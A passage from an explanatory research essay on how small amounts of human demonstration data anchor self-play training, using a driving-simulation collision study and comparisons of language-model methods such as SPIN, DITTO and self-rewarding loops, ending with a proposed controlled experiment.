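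| Human driving data | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | All collisions with replayed traffic | Left the road in replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much brought no clear further reduction, since the differences between 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8% are within the reported margins of error. A measure of similarity to human driving also improved with 30 minutes of data but not with more. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose. However, every version anchored to human data left the road more often in replayed traffic than the program trained without it.

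The program also did better than the model it was anchored to, and caused fewer at-fault collisions than a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving. The demonstrations therefore did not set an upper limit on performance in this experiment. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier made self-play more human-like by anchoring it to a large model of human driving, but did not vary the amount of data.

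This result applies only loosely to text, because the simulator reliably determined the reward. The program could not change what counted as a collision, just as AlphaGo Zero could not change who had won a game. The human data therefore only had to steer the program towards familiar ways of succeeding. When a model judges its own open-ended writing, the demonstrations may also have to correct its judgments, which probably takes more demonstrations.

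Driving data also covers its task more densely. At ten decisions a second, half an hour of driving contains 18,000 decisions, all about steering and speed on roads. 18,000 words would fill only a few dozen long answers and leave out most subjects. DITTO's results suggest that a few examples can teach a model conventions of writing, but learning how someone writes an email does little to help it judge whether a claim about commuters in Southampton is true.

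The amount of human data also does not by itself determine how strongly that data anchors training. Cornelisse and colleagues' program gained about 63 years of simulated experience, more than a million times as much as the half hour of human driving. The frozen model turned that half hour into a penalty that applied throughout training, so the human data kept its influence as the simulated experience grew. Under the theories about mixing data, such a small share would have almost no effect.

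The penalty also used the opposite KL direction from the three-answer example. This version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{anchor}}\,\|\,p)$, becomes large when the program rarely does something that the human model often does, but it penalizes new actions less as long as the human ones remain likely. The formula for $p^*$ doesn't apply in this direction, although Pinsker's inequality still does. In driving, however, the inequality limits the change in each choice of action, and many small changes can add up over a journey.

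### Comparing the two loops from the same starting model

The original experiments do not allow a fair comparison of anchored self-play and self-judgment, because they used different starting models, prompts, amounts of data and tests.

Two later experiments started SPIN and other methods from the same model, but neither included a loop like Yuan and colleagues', in which a model trains on its own judgments. Shaikh and colleagues compared SPIN with SFT and DITTO. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared it with Self-Rewarding PPO, which takes its reward from demonstrations despite its name. Both experiments therefore compared ways of using outside data, and they don't show whether SPIN or a self-judged loop would do better from the same start.

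A direct test would run both loops with the same prompts, number of pairs, learning rate and penalty, so that they differed only in how the preferred answer was chosen. Intermediate versions could take the preferred answer from a demonstration in 1%, 10% or 50% of the pairs and use the model's own judgment for the rest. Running each version for ten or more rounds, and scoring it on a quality measure that neither loop trains on, would show what share of pairs must use demonstrations to prevent drift and how much improvement is lost as a result.
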